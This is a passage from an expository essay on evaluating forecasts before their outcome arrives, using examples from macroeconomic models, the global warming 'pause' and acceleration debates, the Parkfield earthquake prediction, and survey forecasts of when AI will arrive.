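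Bayesian vector autoregressions, which forecast many economic series together, failed most clearly. Their ranges were too narrow, and the failures came in bursts. The evidence against them rose sharply in the United States during the financial crisis of 2008–09, with e-values between about 10¹⁵ and 10³⁶, and in the euro area during the inflation surge of 2021–22. A standard test of the whole record detected no miscalibration in their one-month forecasts in either place. Simpler models, such as one that predicts no change, were often better calibrated, though some also failed at one month ahead.

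A test of the whole record can also miss faults that cancel out. One American model gave ranges that were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s. By the standard test, its one-month forecasts looked almost perfect over the full period, but the e-value had reached about 10,000 in the 1990s. It then fell, although the forecasts were still faulty, because the sceptic was still betting that the ranges were too wide after they had become too narrow.

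Grob and colleagues found that the bets often lost power at longer horizons, even with hundreds of months of data. For the United States, the standard test rejected the no-change model's longer-range forecasts, but the e-values gave little evidence against them. The standard test assumes independent outcomes, so the overlap may partly explain the rejection.

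## Judging by a short trend

Judges who can't wait a decade for an outcome often look at the recent rate of change instead. But a slope fitted to a few years depends heavily on *noise*, the short-term variation around the underlying trend. For example, a forecast of 0.2°C of warming per decade for thirty years can seem to be failing if the first eight years show almost none. How well the slope indicates the long-run rate depends on the *trend window*, the span of years used to estimate the slope, and on how the judge chose that window.

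### How uncertain a slope is

The usual way to estimate a trend is to fit the straight line that makes the squared distances between the line and the data as small as possible. Suppose there are n yearly values, and their noise has a standard deviation of σ and is independent from one year to the next. The standard error of the slope is then:

standard error = σ × √(12 / (n³ − n))

The formula comes from the spacing of the years. In a ten-year window, the first and last years are each 4.5 years from the middle. The squared distances of all ten years from the middle add up to 82.5, which is (10³ − 10)/12. The standard error is σ divided by the square root of that sum.

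Since the 1970s the world has warmed by about 0.18°C per decade, with yearly noise of about 0.1°C. The standard error of a ten-year trend is therefore 0.1/√82.5, or 0.011°C per year, which is 0.11°C per decade. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about ±0.22°C per decade, which is larger than the trend.

| Trend window | 95% margin (°C per decade) | Slopes to expect if the true trend is 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
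| 5 years | ±0.62 | −0.44 to 0.80 |
| 10 years | ±0.22 | −0.04 to 0.40 |
| 15 years | ±0.12 | 0.06 to 0.30 |
| 20 years | ±0.08 | 0.10 to 0.26 |
| 30 years | ±0.04 | 0.14 to 0.22 |

Doubling the window cuts the margin by almost two-thirds. A longer window contains more data, and its ends are further apart, so an unusually warm or cold year tilts the line less. Even with a steady warming trend of 0.18, about one in 20 ten-year windows would show cooling.

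Detecting a change in the rate takes even longer. Suppose warming halved to 0.09°C per decade. A judge who knew exactly when this happened, and had 30 earlier years for comparison, would still need about 20 years of the slower warming to have a 50% chance of detecting the change.

These figures assume independent noise, but warm years tend to follow warm years. If each year's noise has a correlation of 0.3 with the previous year's, the margins grow to about ±0.26 over ten years, ±0.10 over 20 and ±0.05 over 30. Monthly data make the problem worse, because neighbouring months are much more alike than neighbouring years. Fitting a line to 120 months as if they were independent gives a margin that is far too small.

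### Where the 17-year minimum comes from

Climate scientists often say that a temperature trend needs at least 17 years of data. The figure comes from *Separating signal and noise in atmospheric temperature changes* (Santer, Mears and colleagues, 2011), which compared satellite measurements of the lower atmosphere from 1979 to 2010 with simulations from 22 climate models. Greenhouse gases, volcanoes and the Sun did not change in the simulations, so any simulated trend was natural variation. For each window length from 10 to 32 years, the paper averaged the trends in all the overlapping windows of the satellite record. The average consistently exceeded 95% of the simulated trends only when the windows were longer than 17 years.

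Most of the improvement came from the noise shrinking over longer periods. Over ten years, the average observed slope was about as large as the standard deviation of the natural slopes. Over 32 years, it was more than 3.9 times as large. In one version of the satellite record, the ten-year slopes ranged from −0.05 to +0.44°C per decade, while the 20-year slopes were all between 0.15 and 0.25°C per decade.

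Santer and colleagues also compared the measurements with existing simulations that included human influence. On average, 20 to 24% of the ten-year trends in the simulations without human influence were larger than the observed trends, and 37 to 39% of those in the simulations with it were smaller. A typical observed ten-year trend was therefore unremarkable whether or not humans were warming the planet, so it could not test a forecast of either kind.

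Seventeen years is the time needed to distinguish the observed warming of the lower atmosphere from zero, given how much these models vary naturally. It is not a general rule, because detecting a faster trend, or a trend in a record with less natural variation, would take less time. Judging whether the rate has changed will usually take more.

### The "pause"

Around 2009, climate scientists began to write about a "pause" or "hiatus" in global warming. Risbey, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2018), in *A fluctuation in surface temperature in historical context*, found 224 articles published by the end of 2016 with either word in the title or abstract. The IPCC's 2013 report, as quoted by RealClimate (2013), a blog written by climate scientists, put the warming rate at 0.05°C per decade for 1998 to 2012 (range −0.05 to +0.15), compared with 0.12°C per decade for 1951 to 2012. The IPCC warned that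 short trends are very sensitive to their start and end dates, and noted that this one began with a strong El Niño.

*The 'pause' in global warming in historical context* (Lewandowsky, Cowtan and colleagues, 2018) separates three questions that researchers often confused: whether warming had stopped, whether it had slowed, and whether it had fallen behind the models. Each needs a different comparison. Testing whether warming had stopped means comparing the slope with zero. The IPCC's figures don't settle that question, because the range for 1998 to 2012 includes both zero and the long-run rate of 0.12.

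Fyfe, Gillett and Zwiers made the best-known comparison with models. They used 117 simulations from 37 models, and averaged the simulated temperatures only over places with observations. *Overestimated global warming over the past 20 years* (2014) summarises the finding, which they had published the year before, and Curry (2013) quotes the original figures.

| Period | Observed warming (°C per decade) | Average of the models |
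|---|---|---|
| 1993–2012 | 0.14 ± 0.06 | 0.30 ± 0.02 |
| 1998–2012 | 0.05 ± 0.08 | 0.21 ± 0.03 |

The gap remained after the researchers allowed for El Niño, volcanoes and some other natural variation. They concluded that chance would produce such a mismatch only once in 500 years, if successive 20-year periods were independent. But 500 years contain only 25 such periods, so the probability is 4%. By the Sellke bound, that amounts to odds of at most about 3 to 1 against the models. In a 2013 brief on the paper, the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium noted that the same models had successfully simulated the warming rate from 1900 to 2012.

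Three years later, Fyfe, Meehl and colleagues (2016), in *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown*, compared warming from 2001 to 2014 with warming from 1972 to 2001, when human influence on the climate grew fairly steadily. They wrote that warming in the later period was "significantly smaller". They started that period in 2001 to avoid distortion from a large El Niño in 1998 and its cool counterpart, La Niña, in 2000. Other researchers had found no slowdown when they used 1950 to 1999 as the baseline. Warming was close to zero in the first two decades of that baseline, when cooling from sulphate pollution roughly offset the warming from greenhouse gases, so almost any later period would look fast by comparison.

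Both choices had physical reasons behind them, but the paper gave no statistical test for the word "significantly".

### Counting the windows that nobody chose

*Global temperature evolution* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill, 2017) tests a short trend in HadCRUT4, a British temperature record. The warming rate was 0.172°C per decade from 1972 to 2000 and 0.030°C per decade from 2001 to 2014. The standard error of a 14-year slope is about 0.068°C per decade, so the later slope was 2.1 standard errors below the earlier rate. If someone had picked those 14 years at random, the chance of a slope that low under steady warming would have been less than 2%.

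But researchers chose to study those years because warming looked slow, so the relevant probability is the chance that steady warming would produce at least one window that slow in the record. The 43 years from 1972 to 2014 contain 30 windows of 14 years. If these were independent, the chance would be about 43%, but it is lower because overlapping windows tend to have similar slopes.

To get the exact figure, Rahmstorf and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial records with a constant trend and the same amount of noise as the real one. They then counted how many contained at least one 14-year window with a slope as low as the observed one. They repeated this for GISTEMP, a NASA record with better coverage of the fast-warming Arctic.

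| | HadCRUT4 | GISTEMP |
|---|---|---|
| Warming, 1972–2000 (°C per decade) | 0.172 | 0.173 |
| Warming, 2001–2014 (°C per decade) | 0.030 | 0.074 |
| Chance of a slope this low in one random window | under 2% | under 10% |
| Chance of at least one such window in 43 years | 31% | 73% |

A slope that looked like strong evidence of a slowdown was therefore fairly likely to appear without one. For 2000 to 2012, another suggested slowdown, the chances of a 13-year slope that low appearing without a slowdown were 65% and 96%. In GISTEMP, finding no 13-year window that slow would have been more surprising than finding one.

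Even these figures may overstate the evidence for a slowdown. The test treats the 14-year length as fixed, although researchers also chose that after seeing the data. It also assumes that the noise is independent from year to year, and any correlation between years would make slow windows more common. Rahmstorf and colleagues compare the mistake to rolling two dice until both show a one, then reporting only that roll as evidence that the dice are loaded. Two ones have a 1 in 36 chance of coming up on a single roll, but a 57% chance of coming up at least once in 30 rolls.

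Lewandowsky and colleagues measured how often this kind of selection misleads. They picked the lowest 15-year slope from each artificial record and tested it as if they had picked the window at random. None of the records contained anything unusual, so a sound test at the 5% level would have given a false alarm one time in 20, but their test gave one nearly half the time. In the 50 articles they reviewed, 54% of the reported slopes were the lowest for any window of that length since modern warming began.

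A judge can avoid the problem by choosing the window before seeing the data, or by testing only on the years after someone first suggested a slowdown. If it is too late for either, the judge has to count the other windows that would have attracted the same attention.

### Lines that do not meet

The slowdown also looked larger because many researchers fitted one line to the years before 1998 or 2001 and a separate line to the years after. In a *broken trend* like this, the second line can start well above the end of the first. Warming after the break then looks slow partly because the jump between the lines contains some of the warming. Using a broken trend to say that warming stopped in 1998 leaves out the sudden jump in temperature that the same trend shows that year.

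A broken trend can also fit noise more easily, since both the slope and the level can change. Many analysts tested only the change in slope. When Rahmstorf and colleagues applied the Chow test, which allows for both changes, they got p-values of 6.4% for HadCRUT4 and 29.5% for NOAA's record, before any correction for the choice of window. When they made the two lines meet in 2001, none of the five temperature records they tested showed a change in slope with even 80% confidence.

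Joining the lines is also an assumption, and it would hide a real jump. But a sudden rise in global temperature needs a physical cause, and Lewandowsky and colleagues say nobody had proposed one.

Risbey and colleagues checked how much the "pause" depended on these choices. Ninety of the 224 articles gave a start date, an end date and a dataset. The start dates ranged from 1995 to 2004, and the periods lasted about 10 to 20 years, with a median of 15. Risbey and colleagues tested periods across this whole range, using both the temperature records available at the time and later versions.

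The trend since 1998 depended on the version of the temperature record. It rose by about 0.05°C per decade when HadCRUT4 replaced HadCRUT3 in 2012, with better coverage and a partial correction for a change in how ships and buoys measured sea temperature. With HadCRUT3 and broken lines, the trend had been close to zero for several years. With joined lines, it never fell below 0.1°C per decade in any of the records, including HadCRUT3.

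After correcting for the choice of window, the reviewers found only a few isolated windows in the older HadCRUT data with probabilities of 4 to 5%. In the later version, no window had a probability below 8%. They concluded that there was little or no statistical evidence of a pause, even with the data available at the time. The review isn't fully independent of the earlier test, because Rahmstorf and Foster co-wrote both.

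### What a failed test leaves open

Fyfe and eleven co-authors replied to an earlier version of Rahmstorf's argument in a blog post, *Slowdown discussion*. They described two sets of ten simulations from one climate model. In one set, the model's Pacific was free to vary. In the other, the modellers made surface temperatures in the eastern tropical Pacific follow the observations, which included a long cool spell. This slowed global warming from 2001 to 2012 in all ten simulations. Although the slowdown had a known physical cause, the change of slope was significant under the statistical test in only two of the ten.

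The test would therefore miss most slowdowns of this kind, so failing to detect one is poor evidence that it didn't happen. That is a fair reason to study the slowdown, but not to call it statistically significant, as Rahmstorf pointed out in the comments. He also noted that the 2016 paper had claimed significance without a test. Fyfe and the co-authors now considered significance "of relatively minor importance".

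The two sides disagreed more about the word "slowdown" than about the climate. Both thought natural variation had probably held temperatures down for some years while the underlying warming continued. For someone judging a thirty-year forecast, such a temporary dip is noise, even when scientists can explain it.

### Whether the models had missed

Ed Hawkins, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, argued in Climate Lab Book's *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown* that the period was unusual because temperatures had departed from what scientists expected from the models. He thought the size of the slope was a distraction. In the comments, he wrote that if warming had sped up to 0.3°C per decade while the models had projected 0.5°C, scientists would have had just as much to explain, although nobody would have called it a pause.

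A change of trend and a contradicted forecast are separate findings. The judge identifies a change of trend by comparing the recent slope with the earlier one, but tests a forecast by comparing the outcome with the forecast's range. The earlier slope is relevant to that test only if the forecaster expected it to continue. For example, warming can slow as forecast, or it can contradict a forecast of faster warming by continuing at its old rate.

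Lewandowsky and colleagues quote the IPCC's finding that 111 of 114 simulations showed faster warming than was observed from 1998 to 2012. But Fyfe and colleagues noted that averaging many simulations smooths out natural variation, so the real climate should not be expected to follow that average. In ten of 262 simulations, the simulated Pacific happened to go through the same cool phase as the real one, and these simulations reproduced the slow warming.

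The forecasts also depended on assumptions about future solar activity, volcanic eruptions and air pollution, and together the real values had a greater cooling effect than the assumed ones. When Lewandowsky and colleagues used current data and corrected for both this and the mismatch between air and water temperatures described earlier, they found no discernible gap between models and observations.

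They also repeated the test with only the data and corrections that scientists had at each date. The observations were significantly below the models from 2011 to 2013 if they ignored the choice of window, but at no time between 2007 and 2016 if they allowed for it. Of the 50 articles in their review, 31 examined a period that ended in 2011, 2012 or 2013.

Their test was somewhat lenient. They estimated natural variation from the differences between the observations and the model average since 1880, which include any errors in the models, and this would tend to make the range of acceptable slopes too wide. Even so, the case against the models was weak. The original mismatch had a probability of about 4%, researchers had singled out the period because it was slow, and part of the gap arose because conditions assumed in the forecasts hadn't held. The slow years came close to the edge of the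 forecast range but didn't contradict the forecasts.

### Has warming sped up?

After the record heat of 2023 and 2024, people began to argue about whether warming had accelerated. The same standard should apply to that claim, because a window that starts before a run of hot years is no more randomly chosen than one that starts at the peak of an El Niño.

Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could not detect a change in the warming rate since the 1970s in data up to 2023. Foster and Rahmstorf, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026), repeated the analysis with another year of data, and the result still fell short of 95% confidence. Even a large change is hard to detect within about a decade. If the rate had doubled in 2014, from 0.18 to 0.36°C per decade, the slope formula would give a margin of ±0.19°C per decade for the 11 years to 2024, about as large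 as the increase.

A judge can narrow the margin by waiting or by reducing the noise. Halving the noise helps as much as lengthening the window by about 60%. Foster and Rahmstorf tried to remove the effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the Sun, which other scientists measure independently of global temperature. They drew a smooth curve through the temperature record and estimated how much the departures from it followed each influence after a delay. They then subtracted these effects, drew a new curve through the adjusted data and repeated the process until the results settled.

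Two tests of the adjusted data rejected a constant warming rate. One fitted a single curve to the years since 1970 and found acceleration with more than 98% confidence in all five datasets. The other fitted two connected straight lines and estimated from the data the year in which the slope changed. Estimating the year this way makes an apparent change much easier to find, so the test used simulated records to work out how large a change chance alone would produce. The change was significant at more than 99% in every dataset and occurred in 2013 or 2014.

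This is much stronger evidence than anyone offered for the slowdown, because the lines meet and the test allows for the choice of date. Most of the method for removing natural variation also predates the recent heat, since the same authors published an earlier version in 2011. But the result depends on the last two years, 2023 and 2024. Without them, only two of the five datasets reached 95% in the second test.

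The removal is the weakest step. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the methods generally sound but objects that the tests left out the uncertainty in the removal. The tests treat the adjusted temperatures as measurements, although the true effect of El Niño in any year is unknown. If the adjustment left some of El Niño's warmth in the 2023 and 2024 temperatures, it would exaggerate the acceleration. Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge this possibility. They also mention a 2022 study by Mark Richardson, which found significant acceleration in similarly adjusted data but concluded that the usual error margins were too small and that robust detection would have to wait until about 2026.

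Rejecting a constant rate doesn't establish what the new rate is. The single curve gives a present rate of 0.25 to 0.29°C per decade, which is incompatible with the 0.34 to 0.42 given by the two lines. Tandon (2026), in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study*, reports a similar range of opinion among other scientists. Zeke Hausfather doubted that warming caused by outside influences had reached 0.35 and preferred 0.27, an estimate he had helped produce. Michael Mann saw no evidence of acceleration over the past ten years. Beaulieu found the agreement between the five datasets reassuring but warned that the faster warming "may prove temporary". It would take about 20 years of unadjusted data to shrink the margin of error on a slope to the difference between 0.27 and 0.35.

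If warming has accelerated, this counts slightly in favour of the models. Lenssen examined the newer climate models whose response to carbon dioxide is in the likely range. On average, their warming rate rises from 0.18°C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30°C per decade in 2013–2025, though individual simulations vary so much that the rates for the two periods overlap.

Suppose one forecaster expected a steady 0.18 for the later period and another expected 0.30. A 13-year slope has a standard error of about 0.074, so an observed slope of 0.27 would be only about twice as likely under the second forecast as under the first. A slope of 0.36 would be about 14 times as likely.

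## Forecasts of a date: what years without the event show

Some forecasts give a range of dates instead of a range of sizes. A seismologist may expect the next earthquake on a fault in 1988, give or take five years, or a panel may expect a new technology by about 2050. A judge can begin assessing such a forecast before the event happens, because each year without it is evidence. That year counts more heavily against the forecast the more likely the forecaster thought the event was to happen then.

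### Removing the years that have passed

Suppose that at the start of 2030 a forecaster spreads the probability of some event over the coming decades, as in the first row of the table below. If nothing happens in the 2030s, the 20% for that decade is gone. The other decades keep their proportions to one another, but they now have to add up to 100%, so the forecaster divides each by the 80% that is left:

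updated probability = original probability / probability of "not yet"

| | 2030s | 2040s | 2050s | 2060 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of 2030 | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| After a quiet 2030s | – | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| After a quiet 2040s as well | – | – | 60% | 40% |

The forecast's median date is initially 2050. If the probability is spread evenly within each decade, the median moves to 2053 after one decade without the event and to 2058 after two. The forecaster hasn't changed their mind, so a later date is not in itself an admission of error. The median wait still falls, from 20 years to 13 and then to eight.

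### Scoring a forecast before the event arrives

Until the event happens, the judge can score a forecast by the probability it originally gave to the event not having happened yet. In the example, this is 80% at the start of 2040 and 50% at the start of 2050. Suppose a rival had given 60% to the 2030s, 30% to the 2040s and 10% to everything later. The rival's probabilities are 40% and 10%, so the likelihood ratio favours the first forecaster by 2 to 1 after one decade without the event and by 5 to 1 after two.

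The probability of "not yet" is also a tail probability, and a judge might reject a forecast once that probability falls below 5%. Checking every year creates no extra false alarms, unlike with counts of hits and misses. If the forecaster's probabilities are right, the event will come after the 95% date only one time in 20, however often the judge checks.

The score has to cover every forecast the forecaster has made about the event. Someone who says every ten years that the event has an even chance of happening within the next ten may never seem wrong, but their forecasts imply only a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of three decades passing without it.

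Years without the event can't show that a late forecast was good, either. A sceptic who said the event would never happen gave "not yet" a probability of 100%, and no forecast can score higher than that until the event happens. The sceptic's score then drops to zero, and the judge compares the probabilities that the other forecasters gave to the actual date.

### The Parkfield forecast

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas fault in central California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985), both of the US Geological Survey, forecast the next one for the start of 1988, with 95% confidence that it would come before 1993. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (Michael and Langbein, 1993), theirs was the first forecast approved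 by the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, which advises the survey. The forecast helped bring a dense network of instruments to the area.

The intervals between the earthquakes averaged 22 years, but the last two were 12 and 32. Bakun and Lindh explained both by supposing that the 1934 earthquake had come about ten years early. In their model, stress on the fault builds up at a constant rate until the fault breaks. A disturbance can set off an earthquake early, but no earthquake can be late. A magnitude 5 shock 55 hours before the 1934 earthquake might have been such a disturbance. They therefore left 1934 out, kept its place in the numbering, and fitted a straight line to the other five dates:

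date of earthquake number n = 1836.2 + 21.7 × n

The 1966 earthquake is number 6, so number 7 was forecast for the start of 1988, with a 95% margin of 5.2 years on either side. That range ends in the spring of 1993, although the paper's summary gives the limit as "before 1993".

In a note at the end, Bakun and Lindh were more guarded, calling the significance of the 95% range "extremely limited" with so few data. Using another method, they put the chance of an earthquake by the spring of 1993 at 67%, compared with 31% if earthquakes struck at random at the same average rate.

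In October 1992 a smaller shock near Parkfield triggered the highest alert level, which meant a 37% chance of the expected earthquake within 72 hours. The earthquake didn't come in those 72 hours or by the end of the year. The next magnitude 6 earthquake at Parkfield struck on 28 September 2004.

### A range too narrow for the record

Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, objected to the forecast before the earthquake had happened. The 95% range ran from late 1982 to early 1993, with half of the remaining 5% assigned to dates before late 1982. That made little sense, because everyone knew in 1985 that the earthquake hadn't happened yet. Putting the whole 5% at the late end reduces the margin from 3.18 standard errors to 2.35. Each standard error is about 1.6 years, so the forecast expired in October 1991. If Bakun and Lindh had also removed the probability of an earthquake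 before August 1985 and scaled up the rest, the limit would have been about January 1992.

Savage's larger complaint was that Bakun and Lindh had left out the 1934 earthquake because it didn't fit. Even if the predicted earthquake came soon, he wrote, less contrived hypotheses would explain it better. The figures in Bakun and Lindh's note support him. An earthquake before the deadline was only about three times as likely under their forecast (95%) as under a constant chance (31%), so one would have been modest evidence for their model.

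Fitting the same kind of line to all six dates gives a forecast of 1983 with a 95% margin of 17 years. Leaving out one earthquake therefore made the range less than a third as wide. But even the wider range ends in 2000. A straight line assumes that earthquakes return to a fixed schedule after one comes early or late. If the wait instead starts afresh after each earthquake, the forecaster should work from the intervals between earthquakes.

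The five intervals known in 1985 were 24.07, 20.08, 21.02, 12.25 and 32.05 years, as González, Gómez and Pacheco, in *Updating Seismic Hazard at Parkfield*, list them. Their mean is 21.89 and their standard deviation is 7.16. Five intervals are too few to fix either number well. Student's t, the fat-tailed curve used earlier for sunspots, allows for a poorly known standard deviation. The forecaster also has to widen the spread a little because the mean is uncertain:

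7.16 × √(1 + 1/5) = 7.84 years

The 2004 earthquake ended an interval of 38.25 years, so it was this far out:

(38.25 − 21.89) / 7.84 = 2.09

For five intervals, the curve puts 5% of its probability above 2.13. It gave a 5.3% probability of an earthquake as late as the one in 2004, so a one-sided 95% limit would have expired in early 2005, about four months after the earthquake. A bell curve that took the mean and standard deviation as exact would have given only 1.1%.

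This calculation starts in 1966, but the forecast dates from August 1985, after 19 years without an earthquake. Under the same curve, the chance of an interval longer than 19 years was 63%. Dividing 5.3% by 63% gives 8.4%, so in 1985 the chance of a wait until September 2004 or later was about one in twelve. It was about one in six if the logarithms of the intervals follow the bell curve, which has the advantage of ruling out negative intervals.

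This recalculation moves the central date only from the start of 1988 to May of that year. Most of the failure therefore came from a range that was much too narrow for five observations.

Before the earthquake, a working group similarly concluded in NEPEC's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, 1993 and Beyond* (1993) that the forecast should have included the probability that its model was wrong. If Bakun and Lindh had given equal weight to their own model and to the forecast from all five intervals, the probability of no earthquake by the start of 1993 would have been 25% instead of 3%.

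The working group also reported that current estimates, updated for the years without the event, clustered around 10% a year. At that rate, the chance of waiting from the start of 1993 until September 2004 or later was 29%, so the actual wait was quite consistent with the revised forecast.

### What the earthquake favoured when it came

The judge can now score several forecasts, both during the wait and on the actual date. One alternative assumes a constant chance, based on the average rate of the past earthquakes. *Statistical Aspects of Parkfield Earthquake Sequence and Parkfield Prediction Experiment* (Kagan, 1997) gives another, based on the rate at which the fault is deforming and the usual mix of large and small earthquakes. It puts the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more starting in the area at less than 1% a year. The table uses 1%. All the figures count from August 1985.

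| Forecast | No earthquake by start of 1993 | None before 28 September 2004 | Earthquake within the 12 months around that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakun and Lindh, 1934 left out | 3% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| All five intervals, Student's t | 47% | 8% | 1.2% |
| Constant chance, once in 21.9 years | 71% | 42% | 1.9% |
| Constant chance of 1% a year | 93% | 83% | 0.8% |

By the start of 1993, the years without an earthquake favored a constant chance, averaging one earthquake every 21.9 years, over the published forecast by about 23 to 1. The earthquake's eventual date clearly contradicted the published forecast, and every rival forecast had given that date at least 40 times the probability that the published one did.

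The most successful of the other three gave the date only 2.3 times the probability that the least successful did. The earthquake therefore did not settle whether magnitude 6 earthquakes at Parkfield come at fairly regular intervals or at random. Kagan had warned in 1997 that the experiment could not be expected to give statistically significant results for many decades.

### Right place, right size

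Defenders of the forecast point out that the date was only one part of it. According to *Comparison with the forecast*, by CISN, a network of Californian earthquake agencies, the 2004 earthquake broke the same section of the fault as its predecessors and was about as large. The NEPEC working group had argued in 1993 that Parkfield was still the most likely place in the United States to record a moderate earthquake, and that advice turned out well. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, call the 2004 earthquake the best recorded to that date, thanks to the instruments that scientists had installed while waiting for it.

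The correct place and size are weaker evidence for the model, though. Anyone who expected past earthquakes to repeat would have named Parkfield and magnitude 6, even if they thought the timing was random. A forecast of the place alone also has no end date, so an earthquake was almost certain to confirm it eventually.

Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that the 2004 earthquake differed from the predicted one in character as well as date, and that it was to be expected under a simple null hypothesis, without any special model of Parkfield. Bakun and Lindh had described a repeating earthquake that starts at the northwest end of the section and breaks towards the southeast. The 2004 earthquake started at the southeast end and broke towards the northwest. A magnitude 5 foreshock came 17 minutes before each of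 the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes, but there was none in 2004.

Jackson and Kagan also found the forecast too vague. Kagan, Jackson and Geller (2012), in *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884*, argue that almost any earthquake between magnitude 5.5 and 7.5 with a rupture longer than 20 km would have matched at least one published description. This vagueness would have made a success hard to interpret, but the forecast still failed, because no earthquake fitting even the loosest description came in time.

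One argument against the idea that the fault at Parkfield has its own repeating earthquake is weaker than it looks. Recorded earthquakes in the area from 1967 to 2005 fit the ordinary pattern, in which each step up in magnitude is several times rarer than the last, whereas a repeating earthquake should have produced a surplus at magnitude 6. But 39 years should contain only about two such earthquakes even if the repeating model is right, and there was one. The period also begins just after the 1966 earthquake, and starting a year earlier would have doubled the count.

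One possible excuse for the late date is the magnitude 6.4 earthquake at Coalinga, 40 km away, in 1983, though it probably explains only part of the delay. It may have relieved stress on the fault, and it is fair to consider because Bakun and Lindh had said in advance that they didn't know how it would affect the timing. But Harris and Arrowsmith report estimates of a few years' delay at most, and the forecast earthquake came more than eleven years after the range had ended.

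The other excuse, that the earthquake wasn't late at all, relies partly on data from the earthquake itself. CISN draws this conclusion from current models, using a measure of how irregular the seven known earthquakes are, including the one in 2004. Adding the 2004 interval raises the mean from 21.9 to 24.6 years and the standard deviation from 7.2 to 9.3, which makes the earthquake look less late. A fair test uses only the intervals known in 1985. By that test, as shown above, the earthquake was late but not remarkably so.

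### When the quiet outlasts the record

A long wait may mean that the event is due, or that it is rarer than people thought. Sornette and Knopoff show in *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake* that the answer depends on how quickly very long intervals become rare. If an event has the same chance every year, the expected remaining wait never changes. If long intervals become rare faster than they would under a constant chance, the expected wait eventually shrinks as quiet years pass. If they become rare more slowly, a long quiet period suggests that the current interval is one of the very long ones, and the expected wait grows.

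Nobody can tell from a handful of intervals which case applies. González and colleagues fitted five different curves to the six Parkfield intervals up to 2004. All five fitted the record well, and none was best throughout. They also give similar forecasts for the coming decades, with a yearly chance of 8.5 to 10% around 2030 and 12 to 17% around 2041. But if the fault stays quiet after that, the yearly chance falls towards zero from 2053 under one curve, rises towards certainty under another, and levels off at 13%, 26% and 38% under the other three.

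All five forecasts give at least a 99% chance of an earthquake by late 2057. If none had happened by then, that would be strong evidence against all five, and would probably mean that something about Parkfield had changed.

The expected wait can grow as a quiet spell continues, even if earthquakes are completely random. Sornette and Knopoff point out that a forecaster usually has to estimate the average interval from a record that includes the current quiet spell, so the estimate rises as the spell gets longer.

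Researchers can test a forecasting model sooner by watching many faults at once. Kagan and colleagues recommend using a region large enough to produce 15 to 20 relevant earthquakes within a few years. Researchers tested forecasts for the whole Pacific Rim that assumed long-quiet sections were due for an earthquake, and found that they did worse than a random model.

### Arrival dates for AI

Forecasts of when AI will match human professionals take the same form. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2050 from AI experts and 2047 from superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The dates are for a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

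For both dates, the survey asked for the year in which most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, assuming that this happens before 2100. The median respondent in each group gave it an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives a rough overall forecast, which the judge can update in the usual way.

| | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall | Overall, if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2039 |
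|---|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% | – |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% | 75% |

The overall median is therefore about 2057, not 2050. No arrival by the end of 2039 would hardly test the forecast, because the experts' figures give that outcome at least an 80% chance. It would move the overall median to about 2065. The press might report this as experts losing faith in AI, but the shift would follow from what they said in 2026. The experts' and superforecasters' medians are only three years apart, so no single arrival date could show which group was better.

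Some forecasters expect much earlier dates. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). This milestone differs slightly from the expert panel's but is close enough for a rough comparison. If 2027 passes without such a system, the likelihood ratio will favour the panel by less than 3 to 1.

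An arrival in 2027 would be much stronger evidence the other way. If the experts' 20% is spread evenly over the years to 2039, they gave only about a 2% chance to an arrival before 2028, and the ratio would favour Lifland and colleagues by at least 15 to 1. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes an apparent early arrival. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but AI seems to have done so in September 2026. How much this counts against the researchers depends on the probability they gave to the first few years, which can't be worked out from their median.

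Lifland and colleagues also predict, as their main forecast, that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if governments and companies don't deliberately slow development substantially. If there is such a slowdown and the AI doesn't arrive that year, the forecast will remain untested.

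## Evidence that arrives before the outcome

During a ten-year wait, a judge can learn from years without an event, from revisions to the forecast, and from the nearer-term predictions that the underlying model usually produces. Researchers can also test the method on past data or check its author's record on questions that resolve sooner. Some of this evidence reveals much more about the forecast than the rest.

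### Revisions

If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance but expects to give it 40% next year, the forecaster already has some reason to believe 40% and should say 40% now. A sound forecaster therefore expects upward and downward revisions to balance. The probabilities they might give next year, weighted by how likely each is, average out to today's.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, use this principle to work out how large revisions should be. They measure the uncertainty of a probability π as π(1 − π), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. They measure movement by squaring each revision and adding up the squares. For a sound forecaster:

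expected movement = uncertainty at the start − expected uncertainty at the end

If π is the current probability and π′ is the next one, the average of π′ is π, so the average squared revision equals the average of π′² minus π². The average fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is measured as π(1 − π), is the same amount.

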